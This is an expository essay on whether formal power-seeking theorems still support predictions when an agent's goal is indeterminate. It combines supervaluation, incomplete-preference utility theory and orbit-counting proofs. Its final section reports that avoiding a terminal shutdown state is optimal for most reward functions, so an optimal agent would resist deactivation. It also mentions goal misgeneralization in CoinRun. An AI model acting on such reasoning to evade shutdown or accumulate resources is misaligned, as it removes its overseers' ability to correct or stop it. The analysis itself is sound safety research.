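# Do power-seeking theorems hold under every admissible reward function?

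## Background: goals, optimal choice and instrumental convergence

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about what an agent would do if it made the best possible choices for its goal. Roughly, they show that in many environments most goals make it optimal to keep options open and avoid being shut down. They formalize an older idea, instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals may have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation or gathering resources. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed the first formal theory of these tendencies in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They did so partly to clarify a dispute between researchers who expected highly intelligent machines to seek power and others who suspected that this expectation came from picturing machines as people.

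For a given environment, the theorems compare how many goals make one action best with how many make another best. A different problem arises when there is no fact about exactly which goal an agent has. Supervaluation, one philosophical approach to such cases, counts a statement as true only if it holds on every acceptable way of making the goal precise. It is not obvious whether a result about most goals can support a prediction that must hold for every acceptable goal, and the answer depends on details of both the theorems and supervaluation.

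### States, actions and rewards

The theorems use a standard model of choice over time, the Markov decision process, which goes back to operations research in the 1950s. The model has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. A transition function gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. These probabilities do not depend on how the agent reached its current state.

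A reward function represents what an agent aims at by assigning a number to each state, with higher numbers for states that serve the aim better. Where only the final outcome matters, many writers speak of a utility function over outcomes instead, and "goal" is the short word for either. In machine learning, "reward" also means the signal that developers use to train a system. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, note that this signal modifies a network without guaranteeing that the network will aim at the signal in new situations. Here a reward function stands for the agent's own goal, which may differ from what its developers rewarded.

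A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. To score a policy, the model adds up the rewards of the states that the agent passes through, with a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards further in the future. The value of policy π from state s under reward function R is

$$V_R^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \mathbb{E}[R(s_t)],$$

where s_t is the state after t steps and the symbol 𝔼 marks an average over chance events. An optimal policy is one whose value no other policy exceeds, from any state. Every reward function has at least one, and some have many: if all states carry the same reward, every policy is optimal.

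A policy is therefore optimal only relative to a goal. In a maze, for example, no action is optimal until someone supplies a reward function. Turner and colleagues leave the reward function out of the environment's description and ask how many reward functions make a given action optimal. The answer depends only on the environment's layout and on how reward functions are counted. This question still concerns optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments.

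### Off, cherry or apple

The running example is adapted from one by Turner and Tadepalli based on the video game Pac-Man. In the original, a ghost kills the player if they go left, while going right lets them reach a cherry or an apple. Here, shutdown replaces death. The agent first chooses left or right. Going left shuts it down permanently. Going right takes it to a fork, where it picks the cherry or the apple and keeps that fruit forever.

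We can write a reward function as three numbers, the rewards for off, cherry and apple in that order. The optimal policy is to go right and take the cherry under (0, 10, 5), to go right and take the apple under (0, 5, 10), and to go left under (10, 5, 0).

Discounting complicates this slightly, because the agent reaches off in one step and a fruit only in two. Suppose off is worth 10 per step, the cherry 10.5, and everything else nothing. With γ = 0.9, going left has a value of 90 and going right for the cherry about 85, so the agent should switch itself off even though it would rather have the cherry. With γ = 0.99 the figures are 990 and about 1,029, and right is optimal. To keep such timing effects out of the way, the example lets only the final outcome count, as Turner and Tadepalli do. This amounts to maximizing average reward over an endless run. Going right is then optimal exactly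 when

$$\max\{R(\text{cherry}),\, R(\text{apple})\} \ge R(\text{off}),$$

and it is the only optimal choice when the inequality is strict.

These reward functions assign no reward to going right itself. Going right has only instrumental value, because it leads to both fruits and lets the agent delay choosing between them until the fork. A reward function that ranks being off highest is not defective, since an engineer might want a machine to switch off once it has finished its work.

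### Bostrom's thesis and its two parts

The usual reference for instrumental convergence is *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He paired it with what he called the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal. If that is right, an observer can infer little about an agent's goals from its being very intelligent. Bostrom argued that prediction is still possible, because some means are useful for so many goals that the observer need not know which one the agent has.

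Bostrom holds that several instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would raise an agent's chances of realizing its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that these values "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His first example is self-preservation, because an agent with a goal about the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists, even if it places no value on its own survival. Another is acquiring resources, and Bostrom thinks the reasoning extends to goals that look modest. An agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips could use spare resources to keep checking that it had made 32, as long as it had no better use for them and acquiring them had no relevant downside.

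He also notes that an agent may not find acquiring resources worth the effort if it has no easy way to do so, or if rivals have already taken what there was. On his account, an observer can predict that the agent will pursue the convergent values, but not which particular actions it will take to do so. He qualifies his claims with "a wide range", "many" and "likely", and never writes "all", though a looser statement in the same paper refers to "almost any" intelligent agent.

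Bostrom's formulation combines two claims that Thorstad (2026) separates in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Goal Realization says that certain values would help to realize a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit says that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those values. Bostrom asserts Goal Realization and takes Goal Pursuit to follow from it. Thorstad replies that Goal Pursuit is much harder to establish, because it is about what agents will do, and an agent usually cares about several things at once. He observes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He adds that the inference assumes that artificial agents are well described as having goals and optimizing for them, which may not be true.

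A reward function that represented everything Thorstad cares about would give a low value to being rich through robbery, so robbing the bank would not be optimal under it, however useful the money. An action can be useful without being optimal, because an optimal action must be best by everything the reward function counts. A theorem about optimal action therefore already allows for scruples, provided that they are in the reward function. But it does not establish Goal Pursuit, because it counts reward functions rather than agents, and many reward functions may belong to no agent that anyone will ever build. It also leaves open how closely a real agent's choices match the optimal ones.

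### When there is no fact about the goal

Observers often do not know an agent's goal, and probability is the natural way to represent that ignorance. Someone who thinks it 80 per cent likely that the agent at the starting point prefers a fruit to being off can bet accordingly. Indeterminacy is different from ignorance. "Sometimes, the facts run out," writes Williams (2013) in *Decision making under indeterminacy*. The paper's first example is a patch of colour between red and orange. It seems unsettled to many people whether the patch is red, and a closer look would not settle the question.

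Williams illustrates the difference with a thought experiment. Alpha, who cares only about himself, is about to enter a cabinet from which a person named Omega will emerge. He can pay a small sum now to make Omega rich, or spend the money on a last party. In one version, there is a 50 per cent probability that Alpha survives as Omega. Paying is worth 100 to him if he survives and −100 if he does not, while refusing is worth 10 or −90. The averages are 0 and −40, so he should pay. In the other version, the cabinet changes its occupant so that it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. The four payoffs can stay the same, but Alpha has no rule for combining them, because knowing that the matter is indeterminate does not give him a probability for each case.

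Goals can be indeterminate in this way too. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, hold that most human projects and ends are vague. Tenenbaum's example in *Rational Powers in Action III* is baking a cake, an end that leaves open how tasty the cake has to be and how soon it has to be ready. If the baker can have a plain sponge in one hour or a much better cake in three, there may be no fact about which serves his goal better. He never settled the question, and nothing in his habits or earlier choices settles it for him. A reward function that ranks the sponge higher and one that ranks the slower cake higher both fit everything that is true of him. The two functions still agree on many comparisons, such as ranking a burnt cake at midnight below both options.

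*Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) objects that such interests are graded, not vague, because it would be strange to aim at some blurry level of sufficiency. This seems a fair point about thresholds. If the baker prefers better cakes to worse ones and sooner to later, he needs no blurry line between acceptable and unacceptable cakes. But he still has to weigh taste against time, and it is hard to believe that everyone who starts a cake has exact weights for the two, so grading moves the indeterminacy from the threshold to the weights.

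The best-known example in a trained system comes from the video game CoinRun. In the experiments of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent started at the left of each level and earned a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. "Get the coin" and "go to the right" are equivalent reward functions on such levels (*CoinRun*, 2023), so the training reward could not favour one over the other. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent missed it and ran competently to the end of the level.

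The new levels separated the two goals, so it is reasonable to conclude that, of the two, the agent's goal was "go right" all along. But these levels do not separate some other goals. An agent that ends up jumping against the right-hand wall might be aiming to move right, to reach the wall, or to reach the place where coins used to be. A further test could separate some of these goals, but only those that call for different behaviour in that test. More capable systems raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an AI that pursues reward for its own sake, one with a bundle of context-dependent habits and one with an almost arbitrary long-term goal could all behave in ways that training reinforces.

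So far, this shows only that behaviour in training underdetermines the goal, and there could still be a hidden fact about what the goal is. Calling the goal indeterminate requires a further premise. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) come close to supplying one in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, where they conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. Their conclusion concerns whether a system is goal-directed, but it seems to carry over to which goal it has. If having a goal is only a matter of fit, and two reward functions fit equally well, then neither has a better claim to be the system's goal. Someone who thinks a trained network contains a definite representation of its goal, which better tools could one day reveal, will reject this and treat the goal as merely unknown. Both views may be right about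 different systems.

Even when an agent's goal is indeterminate, the facts about the agent rule out some reward functions. The facts about the baker, for example, rule out any reward function that ranks burnt cakes first. A reward function is admissible if it makes the goal precise in a way that is consistent with all the facts about the agent.

There are six ways to assign the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to off, cherry and apple, and four of them make going right optimal for the agent at the starting point. Turner and colleagues' theorems extend this kind of count to far larger environments. But if the agent's goal is indeterminate, several reward functions are admissible, and a prediction about the agent is true only if it holds under all of them. What can we then predict about the agent from the fact that most reward functions make going right optimal?

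## Truth under every admissible reward function

Supervaluation began as a way of handling names that refer to nothing. "Pegasus has a white hind leg" seems neither true nor false, because Pegasus does not exist. Yet "Pegasus has a white hind leg or he does not" seems logically true, and it is not obvious how it can be if neither half is true. In *Singular Terms, Truth-Value Gaps, and Free Logic*, van Fraassen (1966) suggested filling such gaps with arbitrary truth values, in every possible way, and keeping only the verdicts that all the fillings share. Some fillings make the first sentence true and others make it false, so it gets no truth value. The second sentence is true because every filling treats "or" and "not" as usual and so makes it true. Van Fraassen called the result a supervaluation and showed that it makes every theorem of standard logic true.

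Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, used the same method for vague words. His main example is a blob on the border between pink and red. We could make the two words precise by drawing a line between them, and the blob would fall on the pink side of some admissible lines and on the red side of others. An admissible way of making the words precise has to fit what they already mean, so it cannot put a clear case of red on the pink side or count anything as both colours. On Fine's account, a statement is true (supertrue) if it is true under every admissible way of making the language completely precise, false (superfalse) if it is false under every one, and otherwise neither (indeterminate).

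Fine shows why we can't treat "indeterminate" as a third truth value and give rules for calculating with it. Suppose that the blob is a borderline case of "small" as well as of "pink" and "red". Then "The blob is pink and small" is indeterminate, but "The blob is pink and red" is false, because nothing can be both. Each sentence joins two indeterminate statements with "and", so any rule that depends only on the values of the parts must give both the same value. Fine calls logical links like the one between "pink" and "red" penumbral connections. Supervaluation preserves these links because it evaluates the whole sentence under one way of making it precise at a time. Fine has since proposed a different theory of vagueness, but his 1975 account is the one that fits a goal with several admissible reward functions.

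### Predicting the means without the end

Fine's account is about words, so we extend it here to goals. Let U be the set of reward functions admissible for an agent. The agent determinately prefers one option to another when every member of U gives the first option a higher value. A statement about the agent's goal, or about what is optimal for that goal, is supertrue when it holds under every member of U. Below, "it goes right" is short for "going right is the only optimal choice for its goal", and doesn't imply that a real agent would make that choice.

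In the example with off, cherry and apple, suppose that U's only two members are (0, 10, 5), which ranks the cherry first, and (0, 5, 10), which ranks the apple first.

| Statement | Under (0, 10, 5) | Under (0, 5, 10) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its goal is the cherry | true | false | indeterminate |
| Its goal is the apple | false | true | indeterminate |
| Its goal is the cherry or the apple | true | true | supertrue |
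| It goes right | true | true | supertrue |
| It takes the cherry | true | false | indeterminate |
| It goes left | false | false | superfalse |

To evaluate "it goes right", we take one reward function at a time, find the best final outcome under it, and trace the path back to the agent's first move. The best outcomes differ, but both paths start with the same move, so an observer can predict the agent's first move but not what it will do at the fork. The observer needs no probabilities for the two reward functions, because every resolution of the indeterminacy favours the same first move. Williams's Alpha, by contrast, was stuck because different resolutions favoured different actions.

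The prediction that the agent goes right depends on a penumbral connection, namely that either the cherry or the apple comes first under every admissible reward function. If we knew only that "its goal is the cherry" and "its goal is the apple" were each indeterminate, we could not infer that the agent goes right, because some admissible reward function might rank both fruits below the off state.

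This agent can fairly be said to have a determinate end, getting a fruit, since both reward functions rank both fruits above off. But the prediction can hold without that agreement. If the two functions are instead (6, 10, 0) and (6, 0, 10), neither fruit is determinately better than being off, because each fruit ranks below off under one of the functions. "It goes right" is still supertrue, because each function ranks one of the fruits above off.

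### Sets of reward functions as incomplete preferences

Economists arrived at sets of utility functions by a different route. The standard theory of expected utility assumes that preferences are complete, so that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a utility theory that drops this assumption. The options in such theories are lotteries, which give each possible prize some probability. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy the other standard axioms, and the prizes form a suitably well-behaved set, then some set U of utility functions represents them:

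$$p \succsim q \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \mathbb{E}_p[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_q[u] \ \text{ for every } u \in U.$$

The left-hand side means that the agent finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q, and 𝔼ₚ is the average utility under p. The axioms are transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence requires the agent's preference between two lotteries to stay the same when we mix each, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery. Continuity requires preferences to carry over to limits. If two members of U rank p and q in opposite orders, the agent neither prefers one lottery to the other nor is indifferent between them.

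The economists explain why a single function is not enough in an earlier draft with the same title, which they signed Manolo (2002). Aumann had looked for one utility function that agrees with every preference the agent has. Such a function exists under their axioms, but it ranks every pair of lotteries, so we cannot tell from it which preferences the agent lacks. In the fruit example, adding (0, 10, 5) and (0, 5, 10) gives (0, 15, 15), which correctly ranks both fruits above off but also makes the agent indifferent between them. An indifferent agent would take the cherry if it came with a small bonus, but the two original functions would still disagree, since one of them would still rank the apple first.

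Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, uses partial rankings of this kind for social decisions. If people agree on how to rank two options, their agreement can guide action even while many other pairs remain unranked. Sen imagines that Adam Smith would have given markets a larger role after the end of slavery than Mary Wollstonecraft would have liked, but that they could still agree firmly that slavery had to end. Similarly, at the agent's starting point, two views of the best final outcome recommend the same first step. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, connect Sen's approach to representation by sets of utilities. They have in mind cases such as global environmental policy, where people disagree about how much weight inequality should get.

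However, Sen's view and supervaluation differ even when both use the same set of functions. Suppose that one member of U ranks x above y and another ranks y above x. For Sen, "x is at least as good as y" and "y is at least as good as x" are both incorrect. Under supervaluation, each is indeterminate, but "one of them is at least as good as the other" is supertrue, because every member of U ranks the pair. Sen's agent therefore has incomplete preferences, while the supervaluationist's agent has complete preferences but there is no fact about which complete ranking is its own.

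This can change the prediction for (6, 10, 0) and (6, 0, 10). Sen argues that an agent with incomplete preferences can reasonably choose any maximal option, that is, any option that no available alternative is better than. Off is maximal here because neither fruit is better than it under both functions, so an agent with incomplete preferences could reasonably go left. If the preferences are complete but indeterminate, going left is superfalse because it is not optimal under either function. The two views agree again if the functions are (0, 10, 5) and (0, 5, 10), because both fruits are better than off under both functions.

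The same numbers create a problem for an agent with an indeterminate goal. Suppose it goes right and then tosses a coin at the fork because nothing settles the choice. Under every admissible reward function, the coin toss is worth 5 on average and being off is worth 6, so the agent would have done better to switch itself off. Going right is optimal under each function only if the agent then takes the fruit that the same function ranks first. The supertruth of "it goes right" therefore does not show that going right is wise for an agent that will have no settled aim at the fork.

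Dubra and his co-authors showed that the set U representing an agent's preferences is not unique, since we can add any weighted average of its members without changing any preference between lotteries. If U contains (6, 10, 0) and (6, 0, 10), we can add their average, (6, 5, 5), which ranks off first. "It goes right" then becomes indeterminate, although no preference has changed. So an observer who knew all of an agent's preferences between lotteries might still not know whether "it goes right" is supertrue. That depends on whether averages of admissible reward functions are also admissible, which is part of the larger question of how to decide which functions belong in the set. This problem does not arise with (0, 10, 5) and (0, 5, 10), because every weighted average of them also ranks both fruits above off.

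### Can a disjunction be true if neither part is?

Many people find it hard to accept that "its goal is the cherry or the apple" could be true when neither "its goal is the cherry" nor "its goal is the apple" is. Normally, a disjunction (an either-or statement) is true because one of its parts is. Fine replies that this objection uses "true" in two senses. Under any one way of making the words precise, every statement is true or false, and a true disjunction has a true part. Statements can be neither true nor false only when we ask what holds under all the ways together. In that sense, a disjunction can be true without either part being true, because the truth "shifts from disjunct to disjunct" between one way and another.

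He compares this with ambiguity. Suppose John went to a riverbank and not to a financial institution. "John went to the bank or he did not" is true on either meaning of "bank". But "John went to the bank" is true on one meaning and false on the other, and so is "John did not go to the bank". The philosopher Michael Tye pointed out a weakness in this comparison, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports. Before assessing an ambiguous sentence, logicians normally ask the speaker to settle its meaning. A sentence that would be true however we settled its meaning is not necessarily true before we settle it.

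Tye's point is a serious challenge when applied to goals. We could say that no action is optimal for an agent until something settles its goal, even if going right would be optimal however the goal were settled. The baker from the previous section gives some reason to resist this. Even if neither of his two cakes determinately serves his goal better, it would be strange to conclude that a burnt cake at midnight serves it no worse than they do. An unsettled goal can evidently support some comparisons, and the natural candidates are those on which all the admissible reward functions agree. This makes it reasonable to treat supertruth as enough for a prediction, although it does not prove that supertruth is enough.

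Ordinary speech gives supervaluation some further support, but less than it may seem to. Most speakers would not say that a borderline tall man is tall, or that he is of average height, but they would say that he is one or the other. Supervaluation explains this, but so does the view that "tall" has a sharp boundary in an unknown place, because a disjunction can be far more probable than either of its parts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry notes.

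Timothy Williamson's objection, described in the same entry, starts from the principle that a statement "P" is true if and only if P. Supervaluationists accept "P or not P" for every statement, including borderline ones. If supertruth satisfied the principle, either "P" or "not P" would therefore be supertrue, and there would be no gaps. Fine had in effect already answered this by separating two notions of truth. One satisfies the principle and is exactly as vague as the statement it applies to. The other, which he takes to be truth in the ordinary sense, is the first with "definitely" in front, and it does not satisfy the principle. The drawback is that some familiar forms of reasoning fail once an argument uses "definitely" or "supertrue".

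Arguing by cases is safe as long as each case leads to a conclusion about what is optimal under that reward function, such as "it goes right", but not when the conclusion is about what is supertrue. For example, suppose that an observer can predict exactly what is supertrue. The following argument then fails: if the agent's goal is the cherry, the observer can predict that it will take the cherry; if its goal is the apple, the observer can predict that it will take the apple; its goal is one or the other, so the observer can predict which fruit it will take. The observer can't predict this, because neither "it takes the cherry" nor "it takes the apple" is supertrue. The mistake is in the conditional premises. Under (0, 10, 5) the goal is the cherry, but "it takes the cherry" is still not true under every member of U.

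### When the boundary of the set is vague

Supervaluation replaces a vague goal with a set of exact reward functions, but the word "admissible" may be vague too. If there is no fact about how the baker weighs taste against time, there is probably also no fact about exactly which weightings fit him well enough to count. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. Some doubt that it exists, or that its levels continue forever. Fine accepts it and finds no natural point at which the levels stop.

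To see when it matters where we draw the line, consider the functions (t, 10, 5) and (t, 5, 10), where t, the reward for off, can be any number. Going right is the only optimal choice whenever t is below 10. Suppose that values of t up to 4 are clearly admissible, values above 8 clearly are not, and the values in between are unclear. Then where we draw the line makes no difference, because the agent goes right under every function that any reasonable line would admit. But if the unclear region runs from 8 to 12, some reasonable lines admit functions under which the agent should switch itself off and others do not, so it is indeterminate whether "it goes right" is supertrue.

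Fine describes restoring a firm boundary by treating anything that looks at all like a borderline case as a clear one. For goals, this means including every reward function whose admissibility is in doubt. This is cautious in the right direction, because adding functions to U can make a supertrue prediction indeterminate but can never make a prediction supertrue if it wasn't already. A prediction that holds under the widest set that might be right therefore holds under every narrower one.

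One drawback of using the widest set is that it may support very few predictions. Another is that we could keep widening it without end. If 8 is a doubtful value for t, then 8.1 seems doubtful too, and enough small steps would reach values that the facts clearly exclude. We can be cautious without going that far, but where we stop is partly our own choice, so we should not rely on a prediction that changes when we move the stopping point slightly.

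### Truth under at least one admissible reward function

We could also count a statement as true when it holds under at least one admissible reward function. Philosophers of vagueness call this standard subvaluationism. It makes a borderline statement both true and false, whereas supervaluationists would call it neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry says there is no formal reason to prefer either approach, but that most Western philosophers dislike contradictions more than truth-value gaps.

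The weaker standard is awkward as a general theory of truth because two statements can each be true when the statement that joins them with "and" isn't true. In the fruit example, "it takes the cherry" holds under one member of U and "it takes the apple" holds under the other, so both count as true. But "it takes the cherry and it takes the apple" holds under neither, because the agent can keep only one fruit. A list of everything that an agent might do under some admissible goal therefore shouldn't be read as a single forecast, since the agent may be unable to do everything on it.

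For questions about agents, we do not have to choose one theory of truth, since both standards use the same set U. Which standard we need depends on what we want to know. A prediction or guarantee has to hold however we make the goal precise, so it must be true under every admissible reward function. To show that a guarantee fails, we need only one admissible function under which it is false. For example, if the admissible functions are (0, 10, 5) and (10, 5, 0), the agent goes right under the first and left under the second. An engineer who needs the agent to switch itself off cannot predict that it will go right, but has good reason to take precautions because it cannot be counted on to go left.

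The weaker standard is also the natural one for criticizing choices. The baker makes no clear mistake by choosing the plain sponge, because at least one admissible reward function ranks it first. Serving a burnt cake at midnight would be a mistake under every admissible reward function.

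## What the theorems prove about most reward functions

Even an agent with only three possible final outcomes has infinitely many possible reward functions, so "most reward functions" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues sort reward functions into finite groups and count within each group. Two reward functions belong to the same group if they assign the same numbers and differ only in which outcome gets which number. The theorems show that in every group, at least as many reward functions favour one choice as favour another, and sometimes many times as many.

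### Six ways to assign three rewards

The rewards 10, 5 and 0 form a group of six. The table lists them in the order off, cherry, apple.

| Reward function | Best outcome | Best first move | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 5, 0) | off | left | |
| (5, 10, 0) | cherry | right | swap off and cherry in (10, 5, 0) |
| (0, 5, 10) | apple | right | swap off and apple in (10, 5, 0) |
| (10, 0, 5) | off | left | |
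| (0, 10, 5) | cherry | right | swap off and cherry in (10, 0, 5) |
| (5, 0, 10) | apple | right | swap off and apple in (10, 0, 5) |

Four functions favour a fruit and two favour off. The last column shows why this doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If a reward function ranks off strictly first, swapping the rewards of off and cherry puts cherry first, and swapping the rewards of off and apple puts apple first. The two new functions differ because their best outcomes differ. Two different starting functions can't give the same result under the same swap, since repeating the swap restores the original function. So each function that favours off has two partners of its own that favour a fruit.

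The argument also covers groups with repeated numbers. The rewards 10, 0 and 0 have only three arrangements, one favouring off and two favouring a fruit. With 10, 10 and 0, off ties with a fruit for first place in two arrangements, and both fruits beat it in the third. If all three rewards are equal, the only arrangement is a tie. In every group, off wins at most a third of the contests that have a winner.

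### Orbits, factors and retargetable choices

Turner and Tadepalli state the argument for any decision procedure with an adjustable parameter θ. For an optimal agent, θ is its reward function, but θ could also be the reward signal that developers feed into a training process. The function f(X | θ) measures how strongly the procedure favours a set of outcomes X, usually as the probability that it picks something in X. A is the smaller set, which here contains only "off", and B is the larger set, which here contains the two fruits.

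The orbit of θ contains every parameter that we can get from θ by permuting which outcomes get which rewards. With d outcomes it has at most d! members, which is 6 for three outcomes and 3,628,800 for ten. Let Θ be the set of parameters under consideration. The procedure favours B over A for most parameters, with factor n, if every θ in Θ satisfies

$$\bigl|\{\theta' \in \mathrm{Orbit}(\theta) : f(B \mid \theta') > f(A \mid \theta')\}\bigr| \;\ge\; n \,\bigl|\{\theta' \in \mathrm{Orbit}(\theta) : f(B \mid \theta') < f(A \mid \theta')\}\bigr|.$$

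The vertical bars give the number of members in a set, and ties count on neither side. In the fruit example, the inequality is 4 ≥ 2 × 2, so the factor is 2. The definition counts only orbit members that lie in Θ, which matters if Θ excludes some reward functions. Turner and colleagues' original theorems used n = 1, which means that at least as many of the counted members favor B as favor the alternative.

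Turner and Tadepalli look for a property of the procedure that guarantees the inequality, since nobody can check millions of orbit members one at a time. They call a procedure simply retargetable from A to B if a single permutation turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B. Swapping off and cherry does this for an optimal agent. A procedure that chooses off for every parameter is not retargetable. Simple retargetability gives the inequality with a factor of 1, provided that every permutation of a parameter in Θ is also in Θ.

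A factor of n requires n permutations, φ₁ to φₙ, which we may choose separately for each orbit. They must meet three conditions for every orbit member θ that favours A:

1. Each permutation moves the choice, so that φᵢ·θ favours B.
2. Each permuted parameter φᵢ·θ still belongs to Θ.
3. Different permutations never produce the same parameter, even when we apply them to different members that favour A.

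The two swaps in the fruit example meet all three conditions if Θ contains every reward function. The third condition holds because the first swap always puts the cherry on top and the second always puts the apple on top.

The third condition is needed because having two ways to move every choice doesn't guarantee a factor of 2 if both lead to the same parameters. Turner and Tadepalli construct an artificial rule that picks off under (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) and (3, 2, 1) and a fruit under the other three parameters. Swapping off with either fruit always moves this rule's choice from off to a fruit, so the first condition holds for both swaps. But the six swaps produce only three different parameters. For example, swapping off and cherry in (1, 3, 2) gives (3, 1, 2), and so does swapping off and apple in (2, 1, 3). The split between off and fruit is therefore three to three.

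### The proof

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem 3.6 states that if a procedure meets the three conditions with n permutations, it favours B for most parameters with factor n. To prove it, pick any orbit, and let L be the set of its members that favour A and W the set that favour B.

By the first two conditions, each permutation φᵢ sends every member of L to a member of W. A permutation never sends two different parameters to the same place, so the image φᵢ·L has exactly as many members as L. By the third condition, the n images do not overlap. W therefore contains n separate sets, each the size of L:

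$$|W| \;\ge\; \Bigl|\bigcup_{i=1}^{n} \varphi_i \cdot L\Bigr| \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} |\varphi_i \cdot L| \;=\; n\,|L|.$$

Nothing in the argument depends on which orbit we picked, so the inequality holds for all of them.

We can turn the factor into a share. Since |L| is at most |W|/n, the members that are not tied number at most |W|(n + 1)/n, and so

$$\frac{|W|}{|W| + |L|} \;\ge\; \frac{n}{n+1}$$

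whenever at least one member is not tied. A factor of 1 guarantees half of these members, a factor of 2 guarantees two-thirds, and a factor of 500 guarantees about 99.8 per cent. If we count ties as well, at least n/(n + 1) of the whole orbit favours B at least as strongly as A.

Turner stated the same scaling law informally in a blog post, *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*. If staying alive lets an agent do n times as many things as dying does, staying alive is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of the variants of any reward function. The bound is slightly loose when the number of ways of living is not a multiple of the number of ways of dying. With 2 ways of dying and 51 of living, the theorem uses a factor of 25 and guarantees a share of at least 25/26. If all 53 rewards differ and the agent can secure any outcome it likes, each outcome is best in equally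 many variants, so the true share is 51/53. Turner and Tadepalli leave the corresponding bound for more complicated environments as a conjecture. In a note added in 2023, Turner called the post technically correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because real policies are not optimal and reward functions are not goals.

The theorem also applies to agents that don't choose optimally. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same tendency for any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected rewards of the available options, as long as the larger set contains n copies of the smaller and the swaps between them leave the full set of options unchanged. One such procedure chooses each outcome with a probability that rises exponentially with its reward. Another, called satisficing, picks at random among the outcomes whose reward reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 3, a satisficer favours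 the fruits in two of the six arrangements above and is evenly split between fruit and off in the other four, so it never favours off.

An agent that tries to get as little reward as possible also goes right under four of the six reward functions, because off has the lowest reward in only two. Bostrom argued that survival helps an agent achieve its goals, but the orbit count requires only that more outcomes lie on one side of a choice than on the other, so it is the same for an agent that works against its own reward function.

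### The same argument in larger environments

In a Markov decision process the agent chooses a policy rather than an outcome, so Turner and colleagues describe each policy by its visit distribution, a list of how much discounted time the agent spends in each state. To get a policy's value, multiply the time in each state by that state's reward and add the results. A set of visit distributions can therefore replace the set of outcomes used above.

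One set of visit distributions contains a copy of another if swapping some pairs of states, and leaving the rest alone, turns every member of the second set into a member of the first. In one of the paper's small environments, the agent can go left or right, and each direction leads to a similar pair of rooms. It can settle in only one of the rooms on the left but in either of the rooms on the right. The right side has a counterpart for every course of action on the left, plus the option of settling in the second room.

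Their proposition 6.9 applies this to a choice between two actions, a and a′, in a state s. It requires the visit distributions available after a to contain a copy of those available after a′. It has two conclusions, each with a further condition:

- Suppose the agent can reach the states that follow a or a′ from s only by taking one of these actions, or an action with identical effects. Then a is optimal at least as often as a′ in every orbit. This condition prevents the relabelling from changing what some third action is worth.
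- Suppose the agent cannot return to s after taking a′. Then, again for most members of every orbit, a leads to at least as much POWER as a′, on a measure of control defined below.

Both conclusions hold at every discount rate. If a also offers a course that has no mirror image under a′ and is uniquely best for some reward function, then the majority for a is strict in at least some orbits. The environment with the rooms meets all these conditions, so going right is optimal for most reward functions there.

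The copy condition is hard to meet because the timing has to match. In the fruit example, the off state is one step away and the fruits are two steps away. Relabelling states cannot change these distances, so proposition 6.9 does not apply.

Theorem 6.13 avoids this problem by assuming that the agent maximizes average reward over an endless run, so that only its long-run behaviour counts. The theorem compares two sets, D and D′, of long-run patterns that the agent can reach from its current state. Each pattern records the share of time that the agent eventually spends in each state. D must contain a copy of D′, and no pattern in either set may share a state with a pattern outside both sets that is uniquely best for some reward function. Then, in every orbit, D contains an optimal pattern at least as often as D′ does. The majority is again strict in some orbits if D also has a pattern outside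 the copy of D′ that is uniquely best for some reward function.

The fruit example meets these conditions if D contains ending with the cherry and ending with the apple, and D′ contains ending switched off. Swapping off and cherry gives a copy of D′ inside D, there are no rival patterns, and the apple is the extra pattern in D. Turner and colleagues expect many artificial environments to satisfy the theorem because they are regular. For example, a robot that can move between three similar rooms has three similar sets of long-run patterns. Turner and colleagues also warn that irregular chance events can break the similarity that the theorem needs.

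### Shutdown as a final state

Corollary 6.14 concerns states where the agent can stay indefinitely. If the agent can reach at least two such states, then in every orbit, ending up somewhere other than a given one of them is optimal for at least as many reward functions as staying there. If it can reach a third, then in some orbits ending up elsewhere is optimal for strictly more reward functions. The corollary doesn't imply that the agent will avoid entering the given state. For example, a robot may walk across the middle of a room even if staying there forever is seldom optimal.

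Turner and colleagues represent shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent cannot leave because every action leads back to it. An agent that should end up elsewhere must never enter that state, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. They infer that such an agent would generally stop people from deactivating it, if it physically could. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

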